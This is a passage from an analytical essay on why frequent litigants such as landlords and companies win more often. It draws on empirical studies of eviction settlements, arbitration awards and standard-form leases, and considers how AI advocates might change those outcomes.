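In this model, a strong claim settles for more than a weak one. Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser described this as bargaining "in the shadow of the law" in a 1979 article about divorce. But lawyers who routinely settle the same kind of case may not look closely at each one.

Summers recounts two studies of such lawyers. Janet Cooper Alexander examined shareholder class actions against computer-related companies that had gone public in the early 1980s. Nearly all settled for about a quarter of the damages claimed, whether the case was strong or weak. Nora Freeman Engstrom studied law firms that process car-accident claims in high volume. These firms and the insurers had arrived at going rates that depended on the injury and hardly at all on who was at fault or how good the evidence was.

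Both sides in these studies had experienced lawyers, so their advocates were fairly close to equal. The going rates reflected the law in a general way, since both sides had invoked it while working them out, and they bore some relation to past verdicts. But people with strong claims got too little and people with weak claims got too much. Equal advocates can therefore produce a rate that is fair on average but still fails the test that equally strong cases should get equal results.

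AI advocates might examine each case more closely than lawyers who handle thousands of small claims. Those lawyers settle at going rates because a close look at each file costs more than it brings in. Reading a file costs an AI system very little. But two AI advocates that settle thousands of cases against each other might also adopt a going rate for convenience.

### What Boston tenants signed

Eviction settlements are also standardized, but only the landlords' side sets the standard. For the Boston study, Summers read and coded all 1,577 settlements from 2019 nonpayment cases in which the landlord had a lawyer. Fewer than 5% of the tenants had a lawyer. She also spent 23 hours in the courthouse hallways listening to landlords' lawyers and tenants talk, and interviewed people on both sides.

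Massachusetts tenants ought to have a lot to bargain with. A landlord who seriously neglects repairs or shuts off the heat owes the tenant at least three months' rent, and a tenant who proves damages greater than her debt keeps her home. A single such claim could cancel the debt of a tenant who owes two months' rent. A landlord who leaves required information out of the notice to quit can lose the case over that alone. Tenants can also demand a jury trial, which is expensive and very slow to schedule, so a landlord should be willing to pay something to avoid one.

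Twelve law offices handled three quarters of the settlements: the housing authority's legal department, one corporate landlord's own lawyers and ten small firms. In 90% of their settlements, the tenant could stay if they met certain conditions. In the rest, the tenant agreed to move out. Summers focused on the 1,008 agreements that let a tenant without a lawyer stay on conditions.

Nearly all of these agreements were typed, and the courthouse had no printer that the parties could use. The landlord's lawyer had brought the agreement, and the tenant typically signed it on the first court date. Over 96% of the agreements contained no handwritten change or addition in the tenant's favour. Handwritten additions usually favoured the landlord, for example by making the tenant pay legal fees or take financial counselling.

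The five other terms that Summers compared, such as a promise to obey every clause of the lease, matched the firm's usual form 99.9% of the time. One firm never asked tenants to give up their claims against the landlord, while the other eleven almost always did, so a tenant's right to sue over a problem such as a leaking ceiling depended on which firm her landlord had hired.

One of the 1,008 tenants (0.1%) got a rent reduction, and 93% agreed to pay court costs. "It's the balance; they have to pay it off," one landlord's lawyer said. The two sides bargained over the monthly instalments, though, and some lawyers asked tenants what they could afford.

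#### Did these tenants have anything to bargain with?

Court files do not record mould or broken boilers, so Summers could not tell from them how many tenants had good claims. For that, she relies on surveys of housing conditions and on her decade as a tenants' lawyer in Massachusetts, during which she rarely met a tenant with no defence. She could see how much each tenant owed and how far the case had gone. The terms were the same for tenants who had filed an answer or demanded a jury as for those who had already lost by default.

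It is also possible that the tenants did as well as they could. Boston's judges follow ordinary trial rules and expect each side to prove its own case. Summers acknowledges that many tenants without lawyers, perhaps most, would lose a trial against a landlord's lawyer even with a good defence. Such a tenant may be better off signing a form that lets her stay than going to trial. Her outside option is so poor that even a harsh form falls within the settlement range.

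This explanation covers only some of the settlements. Landlords also have a poor alternative to settling, since removing a tenant and finding a new one costs money, and Summers argues that many do not want to do it over a small debt. Settling therefore produced gains that both sides could have shared, but landlords kept nearly all of them apart from letting tenants pay in instalments. In 7% of the main firms' cases, the settlement stated that the tenant no longer owed anything. Summers, who practised in that court for six years, says its judges are extremely reluctant to evict a tenant who has paid up, so the tenants in these cases probably gave up more by signing than they risked at trial.

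An AI advocate could help some tenants just by telling them to ask for a dismissal. Explaining the agreement would not be enough for the others, because landlords' lawyers usually read it aloud almost line by line and court staff went over it again before the tenant signed. The tenants mostly lacked someone to tell them that a claim over a broken heater was worth three months' rent, and to make the landlord's lawyer take it seriously.

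Summers proposes that judges presume such agreements unfair and that courts require their own settlement form, with a worksheet that turns facts about the apartment into legal claims. An AI advocate could fill in much of that worksheet by asking questions and looking at photographs. The landlords' firms settle many cases in one morning because tenants do not object to their forms. Tenants with AI advocates would object to almost every form, which would slow the firms down. The landlords' lawyers would probably use AI to answer them, and the two sides might then reach a going rate like the one for car accidents, which would at least reflect both sides' legal arguments.

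### Did tenants with lawyers do better?

The Boston data include 33 tenants with lawyers who settled with the twelve main offices.

| | Tenant alone (1,008) | Tenant with a lawyer (33) |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of typed terms as the firm's usual form | over 99% | 62% |
| Handwritten change in the tenant's favour | 2.5% | 13.8% |
| Added term in the tenant's favour | 0.9% | 13.8% |
| Tenant pays court costs | 93% | 82% |
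| Rent reduction | 0.1% | 0% |

Lawyers evidently got landlords to depart from the form, but none of the 33 tenants got a rent reduction. With so few cases, the true rate of reductions could be as high as about 9%. The tenants with the strongest claims may also be missing from the comparison, because their lawyers won the case or got it dismissed. But in the Massachusetts District Court trial, full representation won tenants substantial payments or rent waivers. Summers warns against treating the Boston comparison as a measure of the effect of having a lawyer.

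#### New York tenants with good claims

New York offers better evidence because the city inspects apartments and publishes what it finds. State law reduces the rent a tenant owes if the landlord fails to keep the apartment in good repair. *The Limits of Good Law* (Summers, 2020) examined more than 1,200 nonpayment cases from 2016 in which the tenant had come to court. It drew one sample from all such cases and another from those involving apartments where the city had found hazardous conditions that were still on record when the landlord sued.

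Between 36% and 51% of the tenants in the general sample had a good claim of this kind, judging by what they had told the court and the repairs that landlords had agreed to make. Only 1.75% got a rent reduction, averaging $1,955. Among tenants in apartments with recorded hazards, 9% got one. Summers found no sign that tenants had traded their claims for something else. Those with good claims got about as much time to pay as those without, and were about as likely to have a judgment against them.

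Among tenants with good claims, about one in four with a lawyer got a rent reduction, but hardly any without one did, except where the city had recorded hazards. Overall, having a lawyer made a reduction at least nine times as likely. The lawyers do not seem to have picked the cases with the best repair claims, since landlords promised substantial repairs to 53% of tenants with lawyers and 51% of the others. But lawyers were not randomly assigned, and Summers thinks any remaining selection probably exaggerates their effect. In the randomized trial in Manhattan, Seron and colleagues also found that tenants with lawyers more often got agreements requiring rent reductions or repairs.

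About three quarters of the tenants with both a lawyer and a good claim still got no reduction. One of them, whom Summers calls Ms. J, had a collapsed bathroom ceiling, mould and mice in her South Bronx home. City inspectors had cited the landlord, and she had stopped paying rent, as the law allowed. Over the next year the court repeatedly ordered the same repairs, and the landlord ignored each order. Ms. J eventually agreed to pay all of the back rent, though the landlord had still not made the repairs.

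Summers's sample had too few tenants with lawyers to check whether the lawyers had traded rent reductions for more time or for keeping a judgment off the tenant's record. If they had, some of the three quarters without a reduction did better than they appear to have. If not, even competent advocates usually failed to get tenants what they were legally entitled to.

An AI advocate that only matched these lawyers would still help far more tenants, because nine in ten had no lawyer. It might also do what the lawyers and the court neglected, by attaching the city's public online record of hazardous conditions to every tenant's answer and requesting an inspection in every case where one was due. In apartments with recorded hazards, only 5.7% of the court files contained a copy of the record. Judges asked for a new inspection in fewer than 2% of cases. Better proof has its limits, however, as about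 three quarters of the tenants with both recorded hazards and a lawyer still paid in full.

Landlords also may not do what they promise. Some tenants who had won a promise of repairs came back to court and signed another agreement after the repair dates had passed. In 72% of these cases, the new agreement listed the same repairs. The files do not show whether some of these tenants had failed to let the workers in. A tenant who missed a payment could lose her home even if the landlord had repaired nothing, while a landlord who missed a repair date usually just promised again. An AI advocate could bring the landlord back to court each time at little cost to the tenant, which might change how landlords treat such promises.

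### Lawyers who keep meeting

When both sides of a landlord-tenant case in Philadelphia had lawyers, those lawyers had often faced each other recently. *How Eviction Court Governs* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) analysed 755,004 landlord-tenant cases filed in the city between 1969 and 2022. The court recorded a named lawyer on each side in 26,259 of them, and in 58% of those the same two lawyers had faced each other within the previous 12 months.

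| | Lawyers had not met in the past year | Lawyers had met six or more times |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant defaults | 17.9% | 9.7% |
| Judgment by agreement | 52.9% | 72.1% |
| Officers serve an eviction order | 17.8% | 26.3% |

When the opposing lawyers know each other, they seem to settle more often, and the tenant is more likely to face an eviction order afterwards. Papamichalis and Ruane found that most of this pattern disappears once they account for who the lawyers and the judge are. Pairs who meet often tend to be specialists with their own usual ways of handling cases. There is little sign that the relationship itself changes the result, though Galanter saw a danger that lawyers who are repeat players would try to stay on good terms with opponents they will meet again.

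Papamichalis and Ruane also analysed the wording of 220,622 agreements. Reused templates account for 91% of the variation in how strict the agreements are, and the lawyer's identity for 16%. The 91% figure is less impressive than it looks because they defined a template by its wording, and agreements with the same wording naturally contain the same clauses.

In their Philadelphia data, one lawyer wrote 99.7% of the agreements based on the most common template with a deadline, and one lawyer wrote 98.6% of those based on the most common template allowing a lockout. No single form dominated the court. It seems that, as in Boston, each lawyer brings a form and the tenant's terms depend largely on whose form is used.

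The tenant's lawyer also matters, but less. When Papamichalis and Ruane compared cases that the same landlord had filed in the same month, which lawyer the tenant had accounted for about 5% of the variation in strictness. Giving every tenant the same AI advocate would remove that source of luck. None of these comparisons involves random assignment, so they do not establish cause and effect.

### A settlement changes the next dispute

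A bad settlement can cost a tenant money and weaken her position in any later dispute with the landlord. *Civil Probation* (Summers, 2023) examined nearly 1,000 eviction cases from eastern Massachusetts over five years. In 65% of the settlements, the landlord received a judgment for possession of the home, but the tenant could stay as long as she met certain conditions. If she broke any of them, the landlord could seek a quick eviction. These conditions often had nothing to do with the original complaint, and half of the agreements lasted more than a year.

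In 2017, a landlord in East Boston sued a family over $676 in rent. The family had paid by the first court date, but signed an agreement of this kind anyway. In November they also agreed to hand in missing lease paperwork, which was not part of the original case. The landlord went back to court the next month, saying the papers were incomplete, and the judge ordered the family out.

Under the agreement, the family could not ask for a jury or demand documents from the landlord, and most of the defences in Massachusetts law no longer applied. They had lost the outside option that would have given them something to bargain with. Such cases are common. Landlords alleged a violation in a third of the agreements, and Summers found that judges based eviction orders on a broken condition more than four times as often as on the merits of the original complaint.

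An AI advocate's advice would therefore help a tenant much more before she signs than afterwards. If she first consults one when her landlord alleges a violation, she has perhaps one hearing left and very few arguments. The most useful AI advocate may be one she can consult on her phone in the courthouse hallway, in the few minutes between receiving the form from the landlord's lawyer and signing it.

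### AI at the bargaining table

An AI negotiator must know what leverage each side has and be willing to use it, so equal skill helps whichever side has more leverage. Suppose that the AI advocates in the $10,000 case both ignored the customer's waiting cost. She would settle for $5,000 instead of $4,250. The company would soon notice that it was overpaying, and would tell its AI to point out to her how long a trial would take.

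*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) reviews experiments with AI negotiators. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can negotiate over several issues for many rounds and work out what the other side cares about. They have been weaker at finding trades that benefit both sides, and people could exploit them through persistence or deceptive prompts. A 2026 study found that they conceded on trades where a person would have held out. Much of the earlier research dates from 2023 and 2024 and tested models far behind today's, so newer models may no longer have some of these weaknesses.

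A tenant's AI that concedes too early would protect her poorly against a landlord's form, because the form is always the opening offer. How much control people keep over the AI also matters. In another 2026 study, with more than 200 people, participants preferred an AI that advised them to one that negotiated for them, but they did better when they let it negotiate. A tenant who insists on negotiating herself may therefore get a worse deal.

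#### A neutral AI after the deal

Yang and Nyarko tested a different role for AI, with one system serving both sides. In January 2026 they paired 344 American adults to negotiate the sale of a web address. In the scenario, a geography teacher had bought it by mistake and a small business owner wanted it. In half of the experiment, the negotiation ended when the buyer and seller agreed. In the other half, after they agreed, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each of them privately about what they wanted and drafted a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted it.

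Both sides accepted the revised deal in 87% of the pairs. People who did the interviews rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale, and also thought it fairer. Earlier software for improving finished deals achieved much less. In one study, only 21 of 163 pairs whose deals could have been improved reached a better agreement. That software required people to reopen the negotiation themselves, whereas here they only had to accept or reject a new deal drafted by the AI.

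The method depends on timing. A buyer with an urgent deadline hides it while the price is open, because the seller would hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, she can safely admit to the deadline, and the seller may also want a quick sale. A landlord and tenant might find similar improvements. The landlord may care most about knowing when the apartment will be free, and the tenant may need time to find another, like the Memphis tenant who used a wheelchair.

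But the AI rarely changed the price. It added other terms that people had seldom thought of, and each side kept any advantage it had won before the AI was used. In a Boston settlement, the method would start from the landlord's form, and the tenant would still owe the full balance unless the landlord agreed to less. The method can improve an unequal deal for both sides without making it more equal.

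The experiment was also friendlier than a lawsuit. Yang and Nyarko told participants that they were not competing for the bonus and that both could do well. No one had a home at stake, and the buyer and seller had no dealings after the sale. An eviction settlement in Massachusetts usually keeps the tenant under conditions for months, so what she reveals can still hurt her after the parties agree on an amount. If she tells the AI in March that she may lose her job in the summer, she has to trust it not to tell a landlord who can take her back to court over one missed payment.

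## Do frequent litigants win more for reasons other than better lawyers?

A company that goes to court every week usually has a lawyer who does the same, so it might win because of the lawyer or because of other advantages of litigating often. To tell which, a researcher would need disputes of equal strength, with equally good lawyers on both sides, that differ only in how often one side litigates. Most existing studies record whether the weaker side had a lawyer, and some record how experienced that lawyer was, but hardly any have information about the other side's lawyer.

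### Appeals courts

The best-known test of Galanter's theory in the courts is a 1987 study by Stanton Wheeler and three colleagues, which compared how different kinds of party fared in nearly 6,000 decisions by 16 state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970. Governments and businesses tended to do better than individuals, but the stronger side's advantage averaged only about five percentage points. In 1992 Donald Songer and Reginald Sheehan found a wider gap in the federal courts of appeals, where the federal government did best and individuals did worst. But Stacia Haynie found in 1994 that individuals did better than businesses or the government in the Supreme Court of the Philippines.

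We can learn little about the effect of lawyers from these comparisons, because a government agency usually has both more experience and better counsel than its opponent. Judges also defer to agencies on many questions, and many of the government's opponents are convicted defendants with weak appeals. Kevin McGuire came closer to isolating the effect of lawyers in a 1998 study of the US Supreme Court, where the federal government wins unusually often. He attributed its success mainly to its lawyers' long experience of arguing there. His finding supports the view that equally capable AI advocates would make outcomes more equal, though a Supreme Court appeal has little in common with a dispute over a deposit.

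### Arbitration, where the records are better

In arbitration, a private decision-maker paid by the parties replaces the judge, usually because a contract the company wrote requires it. California makes arbitration providers publish basic facts about their consumer and employment cases, including the company, the arbitrator, the result and the claimant's lawyer, but it doesn't require them to name the company's lawyer. The largest source is the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which publishes data on its cases from the whole country.

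The first widely cited study, *Employment Arbitration* (Amsler 1997, published under the name Lisa Bingham), came before these records and examined 270 awards from 1993 and 1994. Employees won 71% of their cases against employers that appeared once in the sample and 16% against those that appeared more often. Employees who won recovered 48% of what they had claimed from one-time employers and 11% from repeat employers.

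However, many claims against frequent employers rested on a personnel manual, while others rested on individually negotiated contracts. In a second study, of 203 awards, Amsler found that employees won 69% of the cases about negotiated contracts and 21% of those about manuals. Manuals give employers more rights, so employees who relied on them had weaker claims whoever represented them.

Colvin's *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011) avoided much of this problem by including only cases brought under procedures the employer had written. Of 3,945 such cases the AAA handled between 2003 and 2007, 1,213 ended in an award. Employees won 31.6% of the time against one-time employers and 16.9% against repeat employers. Counting losses as zero, the average award was $40,546 against one-time employers and $16,134 against repeat employers.

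Colvin then controlled for the year, whether the employee had a lawyer, and whether the employer had appeared before the same arbitrator more than once. Facing a repeat employer still cut the odds of winning by 48.6%. Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so the chance of winning falls by less than 48.6%. An employee with a 31.6% chance against a one-time employer would have about a 19% chance against a repeat employer.

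Employees with lawyers received larger awards. They also won more often, in 22.9% of cases compared with 18.3% for employees without lawyers, but that difference was not statistically significant once Colvin added his controls. The repeat employers' advantage therefore cannot come mainly from facing employees without lawyers. It could still come from having better lawyers, because Colvin did not measure the quality of either side's lawyers.

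Money also seems to help claimants. Employees who earned up to $100,000 won 22.7% of their cases, and those who earned between $100,000 and $250,000 won 31.4%. Better-paid employees may hire better lawyers or have stronger claims. This is weak evidence because salary was missing for most awards.

Later researchers used finer measures than whether an employer was a one-time or repeat participant. Colvin and Gough (2015), in *Individual Employment Rights Arbitration in the United States*, studied 2,802 AAA awards over 11 years and counted each employer's cases. Each additional case was associated with a 0.3% drop in the employee's odds of winning, so an employee's odds would be about 26% lower against an employer with 100 more cases than another. They controlled for the arbitrator's sex and background and for whether the case came from California or Texas. In this larger sample, employees without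 a lawyer did have lower odds of winning, by 45.6%.

In *After the Revolution*, Horton and Chandrasekher (2015) found that consumers won 35% of 1,407 arbitration awards. They sorted companies into five tiers by how often each appeared, and did the same for the law firms that represented consumers. A consumer's odds of winning were 79% lower against companies in the second-highest tier, and 94% lower against those in the highest, than against a one-time company. In *Employment Arbitration After the Revolution*, Horton and Chandrasekher (2016) found a smaller effect of the same kind in 1,082 employment awards. Employees won 23% of cases against one-time employers and 16% against repeat employers, and their odds were about 58% lower against employers in the top two tiers.

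In all four studies, companies that arbitrate very often win more. The studies are not independent of one another, because they use the same organization's records and some of their periods overlap.

### Do big companies simply settle the cases they would lose?

If companies that arbitrate often settled strong claims and fought weak ones, they would win a larger share of awards even without any advantage before the arbitrator. In 2009, the Searle Civil Justice Institute at Northwestern University's law school offered this explanation for consumer cases. Companies that had already given the American Arbitration Association an address for serving claims, a sign that they had arbitrated before, lost 43% of the cases that reached an award, compared with 56% for other companies. They also resolved 71% of their cases before an award, compared with 55% for the others.

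Later work mostly contradicts this account. Colvin and Gough found that repeat employers were no more or less likely to settle than one-time employers. Chandrasekher and Horton's *Arbitration Nation* (2019) found the same for most groups of companies that won unusually often. It also found that the employers appearing most often at the AAA were about 10 percentage points less likely to settle than one-time employers. The most successful companies settled more only at ADR Services, a smaller provider.

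This doesn't fully rule out selection. If two companies each settle 60% of their cases, but one settles the strongest claims and the other chooses at random, the first will win more of the cases that reach an award. Large employers may also have internal grievance procedures that resolve good complaints before anyone files for arbitration, or they may treat people more fairly in the first place. Colvin lists both as possible explanations. If either is the main cause, part of the gap in win rates is not unjust.

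### Does it help to meet the same arbitrator again?

Arbitrators earn fees from each case, and a company that arbitrates often can choose the same arbitrator again, while a dismissed employee almost never will. Critics suspect that some arbitrators favour the company in the hope of more work. Employers may also learn which arbitrators tend to agree with them. Either would lead employees to do worse when the arbitrator has handled the company's cases before, but researchers disagree about whether they do.

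| Study | Meetings counted as repeats | Result for employees when the pair repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Amsler, 203 awards | All, including the first | Won 25%, compared with 55% otherwise |
| Colvin, repeat employers only | All, including the first | Won 12.0%, compared with 18.6% |
| Colvin, repeat employers only | Second and later | Won 11.4%, compared with 17.9% (weaker evidence) |
| Colvin and Gough, 2,802 awards | Each further meeting | Odds of winning 6.2% lower per meeting |
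| Horton and Chandrasekher, 1,082 awards | All, including the first | No effect on wins or damages |
| Chandrasekher and Horton, 1,659 AAA awards | Second and later | 8.2 percentage points more likely to win |

Amsler's result rests on 20 repeat pairings, most of which involved personnel manuals. David Sherwyn, Samuel Estreicher and Michael Heise also objected to her counting the first case in each pairing. They argued that an arbitrator cannot know in the first case that the employer will return, so only later cases can reveal bias. Colvin replied that an arbitrator who hopes for more work has good reason to please a large employer the first time. He got similar results with and without the first cases, although without them the difference was significant only at a lenient threshold.

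Colvin's controls may explain more than the counting does. He put an employer with two cases and an employer with two hundred in the same group. The larger employer is far more likely to meet an arbitrator twice, so his pairing effect may partly reflect size. When Horton and Chandrasekher split companies into tiers, the pairing effect disappeared. But Colvin and Gough counted every employer's cases and still found a pairing effect.

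The positive result in the last row could arise without bias, as Colvin had already suggested. Experienced lawyers for an employee and an employer may agree to keep using an arbitrator they both consider fair, as unions and companies do. These cases would raise employees' win rate and hide any bias in the other cases. Chandrasekher and Horton also found that claimants in injury cases at JAMS, another large provider, were 63 percentage points more likely to win if their own law firm had appeared before the arbitrator, though the sample was only 107 awards.

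The pairing effect is at most a small part of the advantage held by companies that arbitrate often. An AI advocate could offset some of it by searching published records for an arbitrator's past rulings, which a company's lawyer may already know from experience. But it could do nothing about an arbitrator who favors a company to get its next case. The problem should be smaller in court, since the parties don't choose or pay the judge.

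### The case for better lawyers

Chandrasekher and Horton also provide the best evidence that lawyers matter more than how often the company appears in arbitration. They collected 40,775 cases that people and companies filed between 2010 and 2016 with the AAA, JAMS, ADR Services and the arbitration system of Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group whose patients arbitrate malpractice claims. In several of these settings, having a law firm with arbitration experience changed a claimant's chances of winning more than anything else they measured.

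The table shows their estimates in percentage points. The first column compares the most frequent companies with one-time companies. The other two compare claimants who had a lawyer with claimants who had none.

| Type of case (awards) | Facing the most frequent companies | Law firm with one case at that provider | Law firm with more cases there |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, consumer (4,554) | −23.4 | +6.9 | −7.6 to +6.7 |
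| AAA, employment (1,659) | −14.9 | +6.7 | +10.4 to +16.1 |
| JAMS, consumer (287) | −12.2 (not significant) | +31.2 | +16.8 to +79.9 |
| JAMS, employment (310) | +15.4 (not significant) | +12.0 (not significant) | +25.3 to +55.1 |
| Kaiser, malpractice (980) | Only one defendant | +12.6 | +25.2 to +42.1 |

The ranges cover firms with different amounts of experience, and some of the individual estimates are uncertain, especially at JAMS, where the samples are small.

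The AAA employment row comes closest to the comparison this question needs. An employee alone against one of the most frequent employers has a chance of winning about 15 points lower than an employee alone against a one-time employer. Hiring a moderately experienced firm adds about 16 points, which cancels the disadvantage. But the same firm would also add 16 points against the one-time employer. If every employee had such a firm, the 15-point gap between facing the two kinds of employer would remain. (The calculation assumes that a lawyer helps equally against both kinds, which Chandrasekher and Horton did not test.)

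For consumers at the AAA, lawyers seem to offset much less of the disadvantage of facing a frequent company. Having an inexperienced firm raises a consumer's win rate by about 7 points, while facing a frequent company lowers it by 23. In injury cases at ADR Services, having any lawyer raised the win rate by 21 points, and facing a frequent company lowered it by about 27.

#### What the lawyers' effect includes

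The Kaiser figures are the most striking. Fewer than 1% of the 459 patients without lawyers won, compared with 14% of patients whose firm appeared once and 36% of patients whose firm appeared more often. But 377 of the 459 lost at summary judgment, where an arbitrator can end a case before any hearing because the claimant has too little evidence. Malpractice claims almost always need testimony from a medical expert. An AI advocate could tell a patient this at the outset, find suitable experts and draft the questions, but someone still has to pay the expert. A lawyer who works for a share of the award often pays the expert in advance, and declines cases that seem unlikely to repay the cost.

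The apparent effect of experienced lawyers comes partly from money and partly from their choice of clients. Claimants with experienced firms were up to 26 percentage points more likely to end their cases before an award, and those without lawyers may have pursued more hopeless claims to an award. Chandrasekher and Horton acknowledge that selection is a more plausible explanation for the lawyers' success than for the companies'. Their study, unlike the Memphis eviction trial, did not assign lawyers at random.

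The number of cases a law firm handles is also a poor measure of its skill. At the AAA, consumers represented by firms that appeared there more often did worse than consumers with no lawyer. The main reason was World Law Group, a sham debt business that filed large numbers of baseless arbitrations for its clients. It won 5 of the 527 cases it took to an award before federal regulators shut it down. Other firms in this group may have handled debt cases, which consumers usually lose.

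### Experience or the kind of company

Companies that arbitrate often might win more because they have learned how arbitration works, or because of other traits, such as size, good records and expensive lawyers. If experience mattered most, the same company should do better in its later arbitrations than in its earlier ones. If the other traits mattered most, it should do about equally well throughout, and better than other companies from the start.

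Chandrasekher and Horton used 4,570 consumer awards to examine whether repeat companies win more because of practice in the forum or because of their own characteristics. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Chanrasekhar & Horton paper examines the source of the repeat player effect*, the advantage probably came from the companies' own characteristics.

Good lawyers are one of those characteristics, so this doesn't show that position matters more than skill. A bank that hired the same excellent defence firm for every case would have strong results from its first arbitration to its last. It might also have learned a great deal before 2010, when the records begin. The records don't include the companies' lawyers, so nobody can tell from them whether a bank wins because of its size or its lawyers.

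The finding suggests that a company gains little advantage from arbitrating fifty cases rather than ten. If so, an AI advocate would not need years of arbitration practice to catch up with a company that arbitrates often, although the company would keep any advantages of its size.

### Ten lawyers in Philadelphia

In eviction court, landlords' lawyers have much of the experience. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure Organizes Eviction*, studied who brings eviction cases, using the same Philadelphia court records as their study of opposing lawyers. In a typical year, the ten busiest lawyers for landlords handled 82.0% of the cases in which the landlord had a lawyer, though they made up only 3% to 4% of the lawyers active for landlords that year.

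The same landlords also return to court with the same lawyers over the same buildings. These lawyers see the same judges and court staff all year, and can reuse a complaint or settlement form hundreds of times. A small landlord who has never sued anyone can hire one of the ten lawyers and get most of what a frequent litigant knows about the court, but few tenants can buy that expertise.

Papamichalis and Ruane compared cases from the same landlord before and after it hired a specialist. After the hire, landlords filed more cases overall and more often at the same addresses, but fewer cases ended in an agreed judgment, fees made up a smaller share of what tenants owed, and far fewer agreements contained language that would trigger a lockout. The rise in filings may have occurred because landlords hire specialists when they are expanding or reorganizing. The evidence on defaults and completed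 evictions was weaker.

These results cast doubt on the idea that an experienced landlord's lawyer wins mainly by outmanoeuvring the tenant. Perhaps specialists know which terms judges will refuse, or see no need for severe clauses when the tenant has no lawyer and little prospect of a defence. A specialist may help a landlord most by making each case cheap and routine, so the landlord can file more. An AI advocate could give tenants much of the same procedural knowledge, such as which notice is defective or how a particular judge treats a missed payment.

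### How much is skill and how much is position?

Skill probably explains much of the difference in outcomes between claimants with experienced lawyers and claimants with none, though some of it comes from lawyers choosing stronger cases and having money to hire experts. An AI advocate as capable as those lawyers would most help people who now lose because they cannot answer a motion, as many Kaiser patients did.

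The companies' advantage is harder to divide between lawyers and other causes. Among AAA cases that reached an award, frequent companies had an advantage of 15 to 23 points after Chandrasekher and Horton took account of the claimant's lawyer. Part of that advantage could still come from the skill of the companies' own lawyers, and equal AI advocates would remove that part. Another part may exist because claims against large companies are weaker on average. The rest comes from the companies' position as frequent litigants, so 15 to 23 points is a rough upper limit on the effect of position in these cases, not an estimate of it. At JAMS, the estimates for consumer and employment cases were too imprecise to show whether frequent companies had such an advantage. In injury cases there, facing one of the most frequent companies cut a claimant's chance of winning by 46 points, but that estimate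 rests on only 107 awards.

These figures cover only claims that someone filed and pursued to the end, so they miss people whom a company's contract or reputation discouraged from complaining. They also don't account for how the terms in dispute were set. In Amsler's study, employees did much worse when their claims depended on a manual than when they depended on a contract they had negotiated. Equally capable advocates could argue about what the manual means, but they would still be arguing over terms the employer wrote.

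## Who chooses the forum, the contract and the cases that make law?

Agenda control is the power to decide which disputes get a hearing, where, under which rules and based on whose documents. Companies and landlords use it when they write the contract terms, pick the forum, and choose which cases to settle and which to fight. A customer who first consults an AI advocate when a dispute begins has already accepted the contract and the forum.

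### Leases anyone can download

Hoffman and Strezhnev (2021), in *Leases as Forms*, collected about 170,000 Philadelphia leases that landlords had attached to eviction cases from 2005 to 2019. They searched the text for four kinds of clause:

- a disclaimer of responsibility for injuries that the landlord's negligence causes
- an "as-is" clause, in which the tenant gives up her right to a home fit to live in
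- a holdover charge, often a multiple of the rent, for staying past the end of the lease
- a waiver of the 15 to 30 days' notice that state law otherwise requires before an eviction case

Pennsylvania courts usually refuse to enforce the disclaimers and as-is clauses in home leases, and would probably refuse to enforce the holdover charges. The waivers of notice are probably legal. Among private leases without a housing subsidy, about 60% had the disclaimer and 67% had the waiver of notice. Nearly four in five had at least one of these four clauses.

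The clauses became more common as landlords replaced spoken agreements and their own short leases with standard forms, which landlords' associations and websites offer for a small fee. These forms accounted for about 34% of leases that began in 2000 and over 43% of those that began in 2019. They were much more likely than other leases to contain each of the four clauses, and the forms that gained users were generally harsher than those that lost users. Holdover charges were almost unknown before 2010. They spread quickly after the Pennsylvania Association of Realtors put one in the 2013 edition of its lease, although no change in the law or the rental market explains why.

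In Philadelphia, the four clauses were more common in expensive apartments and in richer, whiter neighbourhoods, where landlords more often used the shared forms. A poor tenant whose landlord wrote a one-page lease kept more of her rights. Legal scholars had usually assumed instead that landlords impose harsh terms on tenants too poor to refuse. Hoffman and Strezhnev call it perverse that access to justice for landlords "may have hurt tenants".

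AI could take this further, because a small landlord who now uses a one-page lease could ask an AI system for a thorough one. The tenant's own AI could tell her in seconds that its as-is clause is void, but it probably couldn't get the clause removed. In the data, landlords with ten or more leases mostly put a given clause in all of their leases or in none. A Philadelphia lawyer who drafts a popular form told a student researcher that landlords treat the lease like the Bible, and that his clients "don't want me to tell the other side how to sue us".

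Tenants would still gain something, because a void clause gives them a defence in court that few have had anyone to raise. Since a handful of organizations write most of the shared forms, a fairer form could spread as fast as a harsh one. Hoffman's research led to the Philadelphia Fair Lease Project, which offers landlords a legal model lease, according to the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Today. AI companies could do more if their systems left void clauses out of every lease they drafted.

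The study is limited to leases from eviction cases in one poor city with many small landlords, and its text search of scanned leases misses some clauses. Landlords also chose their own forms, so part of the difference may come from the landlords rather than the forms.

### How companies closed the courthouse

Companies often pair an arbitration clause with a class-action waiver, so each customer must bring her claim alone. This prevents most small claims, since hardly anyone will arbitrate over $30.

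Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, courts must enforce arbitration agreements except on grounds that would void any contract. In *Discover Bank* (2005), California's highest court ruled that companies generally could not use standard consumer contracts to ban class actions over small sums. The US Supreme Court overrode that rule in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 of sales tax on a phone. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the Court held that employers may also require workers to arbitrate individually, even though labor law protects workers who act together.

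Most American workers, including nearly two thirds of low-wage workers, now have to arbitrate disputes with their employers, according to *Concerted Arbitration* (2022), a Yale Law Journal essay. An AI advocate could point out the arbitration clause before a worker signs or a customer clicks "agree", but the customer often has nowhere else to go. A federal appeals court found that Ticketmaster was the only seller for almost all concerts at large venues, so buyers had to accept its terms or turn to resellers, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Mass Arbitration Agreement as Unenforceable Under California Law* (2024).

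### Thousands of claims at once

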